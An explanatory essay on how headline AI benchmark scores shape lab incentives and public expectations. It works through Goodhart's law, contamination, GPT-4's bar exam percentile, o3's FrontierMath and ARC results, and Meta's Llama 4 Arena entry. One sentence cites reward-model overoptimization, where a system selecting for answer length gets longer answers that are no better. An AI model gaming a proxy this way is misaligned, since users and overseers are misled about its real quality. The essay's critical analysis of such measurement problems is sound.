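# How headline AI capability metrics shape lab incentives, investment and public expectations

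## What a headline capability metric is and why it invites targeting

A headline capability metric is a single number or rank that people quote publicly to summarize how capable an artificial intelligence (AI) model is. Most describe large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. The companies that develop these models, usually called labs, publish some of the numbers when they release a product, and outside evaluators publish others. The document that first reports a number often includes many pages on how the test worked, but newspapers, investors and governments mostly receive the number without that explanation.

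Most headline metrics are based on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The score is the result that the rule gives for one model, and a leaderboard is a public ranking of models by score. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026), a critique of the politics of AI testing, uses a fuller definition, in which a benchmark also stands for some task or ability. Most of the difficulty comes from this link between the benchmark and what it stands for. GSM8K, for instance, is a collection of grade-school mathematics word problems, and a program scores it by counting the final answers that match the key. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes the ability it stands for as multi-step mathematical reasoning. Matches are easy to count, but somebody has to defend the claim that the count measures reasoning.

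Headline numbers come in four common forms. The simplest is the percentage correct, so a model that answers 410 of 500 exam questions correctly scores 82%. A second form is a rating based on votes. On the website Chatbot Arena (later LMArena), for example, visitors see two anonymous answers and pick the better one. A composite index combines many benchmark results into one number, so a model strong in coding and weak in law can get the same score as one strong in law and weak in coding. A time horizon expresses capability as a length of task. When METR, a nonprofit evaluator, gives a model a time horizon of two hours at a 50% success rate, it estimates that the model would complete about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

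Researchers adopted shared tests long before companies used scores to advertise chatbots, because without a common test every group reports success on its own data and nobody can tell whose method works. The usual example is ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs released in 2009. Teams competed to write the program that labelled the pictures best, and after a neural network won the 2012 contest by a wide margin, much of the field switched to neural networks. *The Trust Paradox* (Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin, 2026) cites ImageNet to show how quickly a common task and a scoreboard can focus collective effort. Most new models now score close to ImageNet's ceiling, as *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) observes, so it can hardly rank them any more. The teams in that contest were mainly trying to convince other researchers, who, unlike most readers of a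 headline number, knew what the test left out.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

In 1975, when British officials hoped to steer monetary policy by statistical relationships that had held in the past, the economist Charles Goodhart warned that any such regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*). The shorter, better-known version comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), an article on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her example was the upper-second-class degree, which distinguishes less well between students the more everyone expects them to get one.

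The psychologist Donald Campbell proposed a related law at about the same time. He argued that the more people use a social statistic to make decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it was supposed to monitor. Goodhart's wording covers only the damage to the measure, not this damage to the activity.

One of Campbell's examples is a school programme in Texarkana, where private contractors taught disadvantaged children for fees that depended on how much each child's test score rose. An outside evaluator found that the contractors were teaching the answers to specific questions on the final test. They replied that they had delivered the agreed goal, a higher score on that test. Most observers thought this scandalous, but they disagreed about whether coaching the children on similar questions from other tests would have been acceptable. People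 still disagree about the same question for AI benchmarks.

### How the link between score and ability breaks

Manheim and Garrabrant say a Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. They distinguish four mechanisms.

Regressional Goodhart can occur without anyone trying to game the metric. A score is true ability plus some noise, so whoever picks the highest score selects for luck as well as ability. The top pupil in an exam is probably very good and probably also had a good day. Suppose a lab trains twenty versions of a model, each of which would get 70% of questions right in the long run, and tests each on 500 questions. The standard error of one score is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500), or about 2 percentage points, and the best of twenty independent draws lies on average about 1.9 standard errors above the mean. The lab can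 therefore expect its best version to score about 74%, even though all twenty are equally good. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on theoretical problems of AI agents, treats this mechanism as the easiest of the four kinds of Goodhart to beat, roughly because people can correct for it by adjusting the winning score downwards. Readers can only make that correction if they know about the other versions.

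How far a high score can mislead also depends on how the measurement errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyzes the model M = G + ξ, where M is the measure, G the goal and ξ the error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, Goodhart's law is very weak, and high scorers are still good, though less good than they look. If the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, so that enormous errors are fairly common, measure and goal become *negatively* correlated among the top scores. Leaked answers could plausibly produce such errors, since most models may gain nothing from them while one gains forty points.

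Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes a metric beyond the range in which its relationship to the goal was checked. Speed at mental arithmetic may go with mathematical talent among ordinary pupils but not among the fastest hundred in the country. Benchmarks often have this problem near the top of the scale. If 3% of the answer key is wrong, a rise from 60% to 80% still means more right answers, but a model that goes from 97% to 99% must be matching some of the key's errors.

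In causal Goodhart, someone raises the score without improving the ability it is meant to measure. Manheim and Garrabrant imagine a teacher who drills pupils in general test-taking skills. Pupils' marks on two different tests were correlated partly because some pupils had those skills and others lacked them, so the correlation is likely to fall after the drilling. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of models that predict human ratings, gives an AI example. Informative answers tend to be long, so length correlates with quality, but a system that selects for length gets longer answers that are no better.

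Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with its own aims. For example, if an education authority pays schools by exam results, a school may respond by steering its weak pupils away from the exam. This mechanism fits headline metrics best because customers, investors and officials rely on the number, while the lab produces it and gains when it rises. That incentive matters even if everyone is honest, because a team with ten things to fix may start with the one that will show up in the launch table.

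*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a forum post, objects that the scheme's "adversarial" category is too broad to be much use and that "regressional" doesn't feel like something the original law was about. The second objection seems right as history, because Goodhart wrote about pressure for control, and a lucky exam mark involves none. But a lucky score and a coached score look identical in a launch table, so its readers need both on the list.

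### Three ways to raise a score

A lab that wants a higher number can build a better model, train the model for the test, or keep the same model and choose which results to report. Readers can't tell from the published figure alone which of these the lab did.

The easiest way to raise a headline score is to choose what to report. A lab can report the best of twenty versions, use the prompt that gives the highest score, allow many attempts per question, or select which tests appear in the table. Akhtar and colleagues found 190 different benchmarks in 61 official reports that major developers released between January 2022 and November 2025. With that many to pick from, most labs could find a few on which their model leads. Labs also have innocent reasons to leave tests out, since old ones stop being informative and space in a table is limited.

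Training towards the test is harder to define. The main concept is contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. It often happens by accident, because labs train on text from the web, where benchmarks are also published. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) distinguishes three levels: exact copies of test questions, questions with the same meaning in other words, and fresh questions from the same source, such as the other half of the same benchmark. Deleting exact copies may not help much. In experiments with GPT-2 Large, a tiny language model by current standards, *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2024) found that training on material from the same domain often helped as much as training on the test data itself. That result may not carry over to much larger models, but it shows why the Texarkana argument about similar questions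 is hard to settle, since a pupil who works through past papers is gaming the exam a little and also learning some mathematics.

The ordinary training record cannot reveal contamination. As *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) explains, a contaminated model's training error falls and its benchmark accuracy rises, exactly as they would if the model had improved. Distinguishing the two requires evidence from outside that record: variants of the benchmark that the developers never saw, questions written after the training data was collected, or statistical tests of whether a model was trained on a given text.

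### When honest scores mislead

Even scores without these problems can fail to distinguish models. Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score reached so far. They measure how tightly the top scores cluster with an index, S = exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the standard error of that gap. S is near 1 when the gap is much smaller than its standard error and near 0 when it is several standard errors wide. They found that 29 of 60 text benchmarks had an S of 0.7 or above, which they class as high or very high saturation.

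The "nearly half" figure is less reliable than Akhtar and colleagues' ranking of benchmarks by saturation, because it depends more on how the standard error is calculated. To keep very large tests from dominating the results, they calculate it as if each test had only the square root of its real number of questions. For a 400-question test on which the best model scores 92% and the fifth-best 90%, their formula gives S = 0.95, which is very high saturation. Counting all 400 questions gives S = 0.38, which is moderate. When they use the full count in a sensitivity check, the benchmarks keep nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% stay in the same saturation band.

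If a test is good, saturation may mean that models have mastered the task. A good test has high construct validity, which is the degree to which a test measures the ability that people say it measures. Psychologists developed the idea for traits such as personality, which nobody can measure directly. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) puts two checks at the core of construct validity. Scores on several mathematics tests, for example, should rise and fall together (convergent validity), and they should track one another more closely than they track scores on tests of something else (discriminant validity).

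An exam that works well for people can be a poor test of a language model. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that pupils take without calculators. Its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score would not predict how well a model handles large numbers. With 29 expert reviewers, they examined 445 papers that introduced benchmarks at leading conferences up to 2024. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Agreement was only moderate when two reviewers coded the same paper, so these percentages are approximate, but 16% is low even allowing for that. When a newspaper reports a two-point lead without a margin of error, it may be because nobody calculated one.

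### From the launch post to the headline

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), who are hostile to most claims about AI progress, accurately observe in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that each new generation of language models is released with a table of benchmark scores. Headline figures usually come from these tables or from an outside evaluator's announcement. Reporters quote a result from the table or announcement, and Branford and Kraft count them among the users of scores, along with engineers, buyers and regulators. An investor or a minister's adviser who reads the figure may be several steps removed from anyone who knows how the test worked.

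Labs, reporters, investors and officials all have reasons to want one number. A lab wants a claim that rivals can't easily dispute. A reporter on deadline needs a comparison that fits in a sentence. An investor can't test every lab's products on real work before a deal closes, and an official drafting a rule needs a measure on which to set a threshold. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026) take a more favorable view in *Machine Psychometrics*, arguing that benchmarks gave researchers, investors, regulators and users a shared language for comparing systems at all.

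Branford and Kraft argue that labs which beat the current record gain recognition, downloads, citations and public trust, and that these rewards encourage developers to target the tests. Akhtar and colleagues write that scores increasingly shape investment, marketing and policy. Both claims are plausible, but neither group measures the effect. Even one documented decision influenced by a score would be better evidence than either claim.

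Sadeghi and colleagues asked eight computer scientists how they use leaderboards. The participants, recruited through the University of Waterloo in Canada and personal contacts, were five doctoral students, a master's student and two postdoctoral researchers. All eight expressed distrust of leaderboards, and seven knew that companies can tune models to fixed tests. Yet, according to the study, all eight still used rankings as a rough aid. One described a ranking as "a prior to somehow limit my search space". All preferred leaderboards based on votes to those based on fixed tests. Seven said they chose models mainly on the recommendation of colleagues and other people they trusted.

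The study presents this as a paradox of use despite distrust, but eight interviews are thin support for that claim, especially as five of the participants had barely heard of leaderboards beforehand. Only three described using one to narrow down their choice of model. A firmer finding, though it rests on even fewer people, is that all three participants who work on language processing said peer reviewers expect a comparison with the top-scoring models. The participants from human-computer interaction and from systems and privacy research reported no such pressure. A language researcher may therefore have to run the comparison even if they think the ranking is worthless.

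## GPT-4's bar exam percentile and o3's mathematics score

On 14 March 2023 OpenAI launched GPT-4 and announced that it passed a simulated bar exam "with a score around the top 10% of test takers". American law graduates take the bar exam to get a licence to practise, so most readers could understand the claim without knowing about benchmarks. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the score as 298 out of 400 on the Uniform Bar Exam, which many states use, and the percentile as "~90th". The previous model, GPT-3.5, had scored 213, around the 10th percentile.

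### GPT-4 and the bar exam

The Uniform Bar Exam has two halves worth 200 points each, the first made up of 200 multiple-choice questions and the second of essays and practical writing tasks. GPT-4 scored 158 on the first and 140 on the second. The percentile for its total depends on which group of human candidates it is compared with, and OpenAI did not identify that group in its launch documents.

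Eric Martínez, then a doctoral student at MIT with a law degree, tried to trace the 90th-percentile figure in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024). Martínez found that the body that writes the exam publishes no percentiles for total scores, and that none of the sources in OpenAI's appendix covered the bar exam. The most likely origin is a footnote in a draft paper by Daniel Martin Katz and colleagues, who had run the simulated exam. They wrote that GPT-4 would approach the 90th percentile on a chart from "a recent exam administration". The best-known charts of this kind came from Illinois, and the one for February 2019 puts a score of 300 at the 90th percentile.

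February candidates are unusual because most of them failed in July and are trying again. In Illinois, 426 of the 710 candidates in February 2021 were repeaters. The median score was about 264 on the February chart and about 282 on the July one. GPT-4's score of 298 is at about the 68th percentile on the latest July chart.

The July exam also has repeaters, about 23% of candidates nationally, so Martínez also estimated how GPT-4 would rank among first-time takers alone. He assumed their scores follow a normal distribution with a mean μ of 287.6, twice their official average on the multiple-choice half. He estimated the standard deviation from New York, the state with the most candidates, using the formula σ = (x − μ)/z, where x is the pass mark and z is the position on the standard normal curve that matches the share of candidates who failed. His results imply a σ of about 35 points. GPT-4's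 score is 10.4 points, or 0.3 standard deviations, above the mean, which puts it at the 62nd percentile.

Virtually all practising lawyers have passed the exam, so a comparison with lawyers has to leave out the people who failed. Martínez dropped everyone below 270, the most common pass mark. Of every 100 first-time takers, about 31 fall below that mark, and GPT-4 scored higher than 62. It therefore scored higher than 31 of the 69 who passed, or 45%. His abstract gives the 48th percentile, but in his table that is the figure for a score of 300.

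The total also hides a large difference between the two halves. These are the percentiles that Martínez gives for each comparison group:

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February takers, Illinois | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July takers, Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time takers (estimate) | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time takers who passed (estimate) | 45th | 69th | 15th |

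The 68th percentile is the safest of the corrected figures for the whole exam because it comes directly from a published chart. The two lower estimates assume a normal curve and combine a national average with one state's pass rate. In Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests*, Martínez says he prefers to compare GPT-4 with first-time takers, or with those who passed if the percentile is meant to reflect performance against an actual lawyer. He concedes that ranking GPT-4 among those who passed has a weakness, because candidates gain nothing professionally from points above the pass mark.

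Writing essays is closer to a lawyer's work than answering multiple-choice questions, but GPT-4's essay score is the least certain part of its result. Official graders are trained, use a detailed point sheet for each question, and practise on 30 essays so that they mark consistently. Katz and colleagues, some of them trained lawyers, compared GPT-4's essays with "representative good answers" from Maryland, whose marks are unknown. They did not grade blind at first, but later sent blinded samples to independent lawyers, who gave equal or higher marks. They argued that any error was unlikely to turn a pass into a fail, which seems right, since GPT-4's overall score of 298 is 28 points above the usual pass mark. Its percentile is much more sensitive to such errors. Martínez estimates that scoring nine points lower on the essays would move GPT-4 from the 42nd to the 24th percentile of first-time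 takers on the essay half of the exam.

The original researchers rejected Martínez's conclusion, according to a 2023 news report in VnExpress, *Stellar or so-so?* Even on his figures, GPT-4 greatly improved on GPT-3.5, which would have ranked at about the 2nd percentile of first-time takers. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025), a study of how to train small models for the same exam, raises the separate concern of contamination, because outsiders cannot verify the assurance that GPT-4's training data excluded the questions.

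### Prompting and Google's MMLU comparison

Martínez did confirm the multiple-choice score. Over 50 runs, GPT-4 answered 75.6% of questions correctly, against 75.7% in the original work. He then varied the prompt. Accuracy was 70.9% when he gave GPT-4 only the question and a request to answer it, and 79.5% when he added context, a template and sample questions with explained answers. On the July chart, those scores correspond to the 70th and 95th percentiles on the multiple-choice half of the exam.

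Google's launch of Gemini Ultra in December 2023 depended on a similar choice. Google announced a score of 90.0% on MMLU, a benchmark of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, compared with 86.4% for GPT-4. Gemini's score was just above an estimate for human experts. OpenAI had shown GPT-4 five sample questions with answers and then taken one answer to each test question. Google had Gemini reason its way to 32 answers per question, then took the majority answer if enough of them agreed and the model's single most likely answer otherwise. Google's launch table labelled the two methods, and its technical report gave scores for both models under each. GPT-4 led by 86.4% to 83.7% with five sample questions, while Gemini led by 90.0% to 87.3% with Google's method, a smaller lead than the one announced but one Google could fairly have claimed.

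### o3 on the ARC puzzles

On 20 December 2024 OpenAI ended a twelve-day series of announcements with o3, a reasoning model, which works through long chains of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI did not release o3 until the following April, so for four months the public could see its reported scores but could not try it.

Two of the numbers came from ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that connects each pair and applies it to a new grid. Most people find the puzzles easy, but GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model earlier that year, scored only 5%. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the test, reported in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) that o3 scored 75.7% on 100 puzzles kept off the web, and 87.5% with far more computing. OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on three quarters of the public practice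 puzzles, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training.

o3 made six attempts per puzzle for the lower score and 1,024 for the higher. It used about 335,000 tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) per puzzle for the lower score and 57 million for the higher. The dollar cost is less certain because o3 had no price yet. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, recorded the first figure for the cheaper mode, $6,677 for 400 public puzzles, or about $17 each. By March 2025, ARC Prize had switched to the price of a more expensive OpenAI model, and Data Phoenix put the cheaper mode at around $200 a puzzle. ARC Prize has since changed the assumed price again, and its page now gives $26 a puzzle for the cheaper mode and $4,560 for the expensive one. Human solvers cost ARC Prize about $5 a puzzle.

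These revisions matter because the public leaderboard had a spending limit of $10,000. The run that took first place would have cost $20,000 at $200 a puzzle, but at $26 a puzzle it falls well within the limit. The revisions did not change the number of tokens, so the token count is a better measure than cost of how much computation the model used.

When OpenAI released o3, ARC Prize tested it on the hidden puzzles again. *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the released model scored 41% at its low setting and 53% at medium. At medium, the model returned no answer for seven puzzles, which counted as wrong. Had it solved all seven, it would have scored 60%. At the high setting, it returned answers for only 37 of the 100 puzzles, and 82% of those answers were right. ARC Prize kept that figure off its leaderboard because the model tended to return answers to the easier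 puzzles first. Quoted alone, the 82% could have suggested that the released model was about as good as the December version.

The puzzle set had not changed, so the drop came from the model and the computing behind it. OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model that could also process images and was tuned for chat and other products. OpenAI had not trained it directly on the puzzles, and it had less computing available than the December version. Going from six to 1,024 attempts had raised the December version's score by only 12 points, which suggests that the lack of a 1,024-attempt mode explains less than half of the fall from 87.5% to 53%. The results don't show how much of the rest came from the new model, the lack of puzzle training or smaller differences in computing.

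### o3 on FrontierMath

The mathematics score came from FrontierMath, a benchmark of hundreds of unpublished problems by expert mathematicians, which the research institute Epoch AI had introduced a month earlier. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and a program can check the answer, which may be a large whole number, for example. OpenAI's presenter said in the livestream that every model then available scored below 2% and that o3 scored over 25% "in aggressive test time settings", according to an automatic transcript on Coconote. The quoted phrase means that OpenAI let the model use a great deal of computing on each problem, but the presenter did not say how much.

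On 18 April 2025, two days after the release, Epoch published its own score for o3 of about 10%. *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) reported this as worse than OpenAI had originally stated, but noted that both the model and the test had changed since December. According to Candid.Technology, Wenda Zhou of OpenAI's technical staff replied that the company had optimised the released model for cost, speed and real-world use, so its results could differ from the demonstration's. Epoch, which had no part in OpenAI's runs, emphasises the testing conditions in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. OpenAI may have used a more powerful scaffold, the software around a model that lets it run code and organise its work. It may also have used more computing or a different set of problems, since an early version of the test had 180 problems and Epoch used 290.

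The new problem set almost certainly cannot explain the whole difference between o3's scores of 25% and 10%. A score of 25% on 180 problems means 45 correct answers. If the larger set of 290 problems includes those 180, the same 45 answers would give o3 a score of 16% even if it failed every added problem. Epoch's 10% is about 29 correct answers, with a standard error of just under two percentage points.

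Results for a smaller model, o3-mini, may help explain the remaining difference. In January 2025 OpenAI reported that o3-mini solved over 32% of FrontierMath on the first attempt using a Python tool, and called the figures provisional. Epoch's own test gave 11%, according to its lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, who was "pretty sure" that the public could not get the higher performance from the model. That gap is even wider than the one for o3, and neither Glazer nor Epoch attributed it to a change of model, so testing conditions alone can probably produce most of such a difference.

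Extra attempts alone can raise a score a lot. When Epoch AI ran the later model GPT-5 on the same benchmark, it solved 29% of problems in a single run and 46% in at least one of 32 runs. OpenAI's December chart showed o3's score as a bar in two shades, and the darker part ended at about 7%. OpenAI did not explain the shading. If the darker part stood for a single attempt, as some viewers assumed, the released o3 did no worse than the December version on a single attempt.

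### Who paid for FrontierMath

OpenAI had paid for the FrontierMath problems, but many people trusted o3's 25% because they thought no AI company had seen them. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to the problems and solutions, apart from a planned set of 50 whose solutions Epoch would withhold. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement. It lacked that permission when it announced the benchmark in November 2024 and received it shortly before the o3 announcement. It then disclosed the partnership but not OpenAI's ownership or access.

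The details came out in January 2025, after a forum post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, complained that nobody had told the mathematicians who wrote the problems about the funding. To prevent leaks, they had signed confidentiality agreements, and Epoch had told them not to discuss the problems by email. Fortune (2025) called the affair "a bit of a benchmarking scandal". Epoch acknowledged that many contributors had not known, and that its contract would have let it tell them that an AI company was paying. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch wrote, "We should have pushed harder for the ability to be transparent about this partnership" (quoted in The Decoder). He added that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems.

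Glazer believed OpenAI had reported its result accurately, but he wrote that Epoch could not "vouch for it" until it tested the model on withheld problems, as The Decoder also reported. His caution seems right, because even an honest lab that keeps such an agreement could use the problems to decide which version of a model to demonstrate.

Later tests have found no clear sign that OpenAI's models benefited from the company's access to FrontierMath solutions. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* compares problems whose solutions OpenAI could see with those whose solutions Epoch had withheld. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the first group and 42% of the second on the main set, but 25% and 55% on Tier 4, the hardest problems. Epoch found neither difference statistically significant. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that five of the eight Tier 4 problems GPT-5 Pro solved were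 among those Epoch had withheld. However, the withheld part of the main set has only 53 problems, so even a real advantage of ten points could be indistinguishable from chance, and none of these results concerns the December 2024 version of o3.

### How far the claims and corrections travelled

OpenAI put the bar exam percentile on its research and product pages, and several news sites and law blogs repeated it, including ABA Journal in *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile*. Martínez (2023) posted the first version of his paper on 18 May, two months after GPT-4's launch. Some coverage followed that year, but Tech Brew (2024), Fast Company Middle East and Live Science reported the correction only in the spring of 2024, after a journal had published it. By then, people could have been relying on the uncorrected percentile for a year. *Why ChatGPT-4's Score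 on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive* (Alexander, 2024), written for the New York State Bar Association, still described OpenAI's announcement as one of the most celebrated moments of the AI revolution. The original claim plausibly reached more people than the correction, but nobody seems to have counted the articles or readers for either.

For o3 the doubts appeared faster. Fortune covered the funding dispute a month after the announcement, and technology sites reported Epoch's 10% within days.

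There is stronger evidence that the o3 score changed expectations than that the bar exam percentile did. Martínez worried that people would trust GPT-4 with legal work beyond its ability, but he gave no example of someone doing so because of the percentile. The forum post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* recounts a conversation with Glazer, the main developer of FrontierMath, the day after the o3 announcement. Glazer said he was shocked, and that because of the 25% score he expected o3 to easily win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. The post argues that both people in the conversation overreacted, because o3-mini later got similar FrontierMath scores and was far below that standard. Glazer knew the problems better than almost anyone, so unfamiliarity with the test can't explain his reaction, but he lacked information about how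 OpenAI had run it.

### The same tests in late 2026

The launch tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, omit the bar exam and MMLU but include a corrected edition of FrontierMath. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After people checked the flagged problems, Epoch released a second version in June. It corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that models scored higher across the board but ranked in much the same order. OpenAI's 25% and Epoch's 10% for o3 therefore probably both understated the mathematics o3 could do, since a faulty problem can cause a right answer to be marked wrong.

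The leading models now have little left to solve on the corrected test. Claude Fable 5, from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, reached 87% on the main set and 88% on Tier 4 in June. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4, missing one of its 41 private problems. Astra scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.0% on its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2, where the released version of o3 scored below 3%.

ARC-AGI-3, the newest of the series, consists of small games whose rules the player has to discover. OpenAI's launch post lists scores of 99.9% for Astra and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. OpenAI states in a footnote that it ran Astra with two changed settings, but mentions no such change for the other models, so the comparison may have the same fault as Google's MMLU comparison. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two results. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software that ARC Prize uses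 for every company's models, which carries forward only the notes the model writes. It scored 99.9%, and cost less to run, with software that also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves. Both are reasonable ways to test a model, and ARC Prize now lists both results on its leaderboard with separate labels.

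## Chatbot Arena and Meta's Llama 4

Chatbot Arena ranks AI models by the votes of visitors to its website. It began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023, was later renamed LMArena and is now called Arena. Visitors type any request they like and vote for the better of two answers, or declare a tie. Unlike the bar exam and FrontierMath, the site has no answer key that could leak into a model's training data, and visitors bring new requests every day. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google routinely cite its ranking when they launch products, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026).

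### From votes to an Arena score

Ranking models by their share of votes would be unfair, because a model that mostly met weak opponents would look strong. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that estimates strength from contests between pairs. Each model i gets a positive strength π_i, and the probability that a voter prefers model i to model j is

P(i beats j) = π_i / (π_i + π_j)

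A program finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. Arena then converts them to points on the scale that chess players know from Elo ratings, where 400 points stand for a tenfold difference in strength. The predicted win rate therefore depends only on the gap d between two scores:

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

| Lead in points | Predicted win rate, leaving out ties |
|---|---|
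| 10 | 51.4% |
| 20 | 52.9% |
| 50 | 57.1% |
| 100 | 64.0% |
| 200 | 76.0% |
| 400 | 90.9% |

A ten-point lead can decide which model ranks first, but few visitors would notice the difference in use. A score is meaningful only relative to other models' scores, since adding 100 points to every score would leave all the predicted win rates unchanged.

The formula also predicts results between models that have not been compared directly. If A beats B in 64% of votes and B beats C in 64%, each gap is 100 points, so A is rated 200 points above C and should beat it in 76% of votes.

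The votes record which answer visitors preferred. A visitor who asks a question because they don't know the answer may well vote for a wrong answer because it reads better.

### Llama 4 in second place and in thirty-second

In early April 2025 Meta launched Llama 4, a family of models with downloadable weights. It released two of them, Scout and Maverick, and previewed a larger one, Behemoth. *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* reports that Maverick beat OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on Meta's own benchmark results. In its announcement, Meta also mentioned "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena".

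That score put Maverick in second place, just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Willison first reported this ranking in *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, then added a correction saying that the model on the leaderboard was not the Maverick that Meta had released. He had missed the word "experimental" in the announcement. Willison writes about new models for a technical audience, so many less attentive readers probably missed it too.

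On 8 April, LMArena responded that Meta "should have made it clearer" that its entry was an experimental version of Maverick, tuned to please human voters (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). LMArena added that Meta's interpretation of the rules did not match what it expected from the companies whose models it ranks. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's head-to-head comparisons and promised to test the released version.

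The released Maverick came 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* listed Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, mostly older releases, among the models ahead of it. The Decoder cautioned that the score differences between models were often marginal, so a fall of thirty places may reflect only a small drop in score. The same ranking placed the older Qwen 2.5 above Anthropic's widely used Sonnet 3.7.

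A Meta executive denied that the company had manipulated Llama 4 to raise its benchmark scores, according to Neowin's *Llama 4 maverick*. Particle's *Yann LeCun Says Meta "Fudged" Llama 4 Benchmarks* reports that Ahmad Al-Dahle, who ran generative AI at Meta, blamed differences between cloud services for other people's failure to reproduce the results. Those differences could explain why the same model performed worse on one company's servers than on another's, but not the gap on Arena, where Meta had entered a different model.

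### LeCun's account and the changes at Meta

In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 "results were fudged a little bit". He said the team had "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results", as quoted in Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. Branford and Kraft treat this as an admission of manipulation. Meta had already disclosed using a different model, a chat version, on Arena. LeCun's quoted remarks suggest there were other such switches but don't identify them. His is also the account of one person who was leaving the company, and Meta had already denied it.

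LeCun said that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was "really upset and basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved". Particle reports that Meta then created a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, bought 49% of the data-labelling company Scale AI for roughly $14–15 billion, and put Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, in charge of the division. LeCun then had to report to Wang. LeCun also described a wave of departures from Meta's AI operation, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

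If LeCun is right, a row over benchmark scores helped cause one of the most expensive reorganisations in the industry. His account deserves some weight because he was a senior insider, but he also had a quarrel with the new leadership. *AI godfather Yann LeCun calls Meta billionaire AI chief Alexandr Wang 'inexperienced'* (Ngo, 2026) reports that he said in the same interview that Wang had "no experience with research". Llama 4's poor reception could also explain the reorganisation. Many people thought the model was a flop, and a chief executive might replace the leaders of a disappointing project even if all its benchmark scores had been sound.

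### Twenty-seven private variants

Later in April 2025, Singh, Nan and colleagues published *The Leaderboard Illusion*, an audit of the whole leaderboard. It combines several datasets that cover about 2 million battles, 243 models and 42 providers, mostly companies. Many of the researchers work for Cohere, a Canadian lab whose models Arena ranks. They disclose this and explain that they began investigating because one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in fewer battles than its rivals.

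*The Leaderboard Illusion* found that labs could test several unreleased versions of a model on Chatbot Arena under code names and withdraw any of them without their scores being published. Between January and March 2025, the researchers collected 5,800 battles from the site, including models' answers about their own identity, to work out who had made the anonymous ones. They traced 27 private variants to Meta, all in the month before Llama 4's release, and 10 to Google. Meta had another 16 on the separate leaderboard for image understanding. They found none from academic labs. Models are sometimes wrong about who made them, but LMArena, which disputed much of the audit, did not dispute the 27. The abstract of the paper's later conference version keeps that number and attributes it to "one provider".

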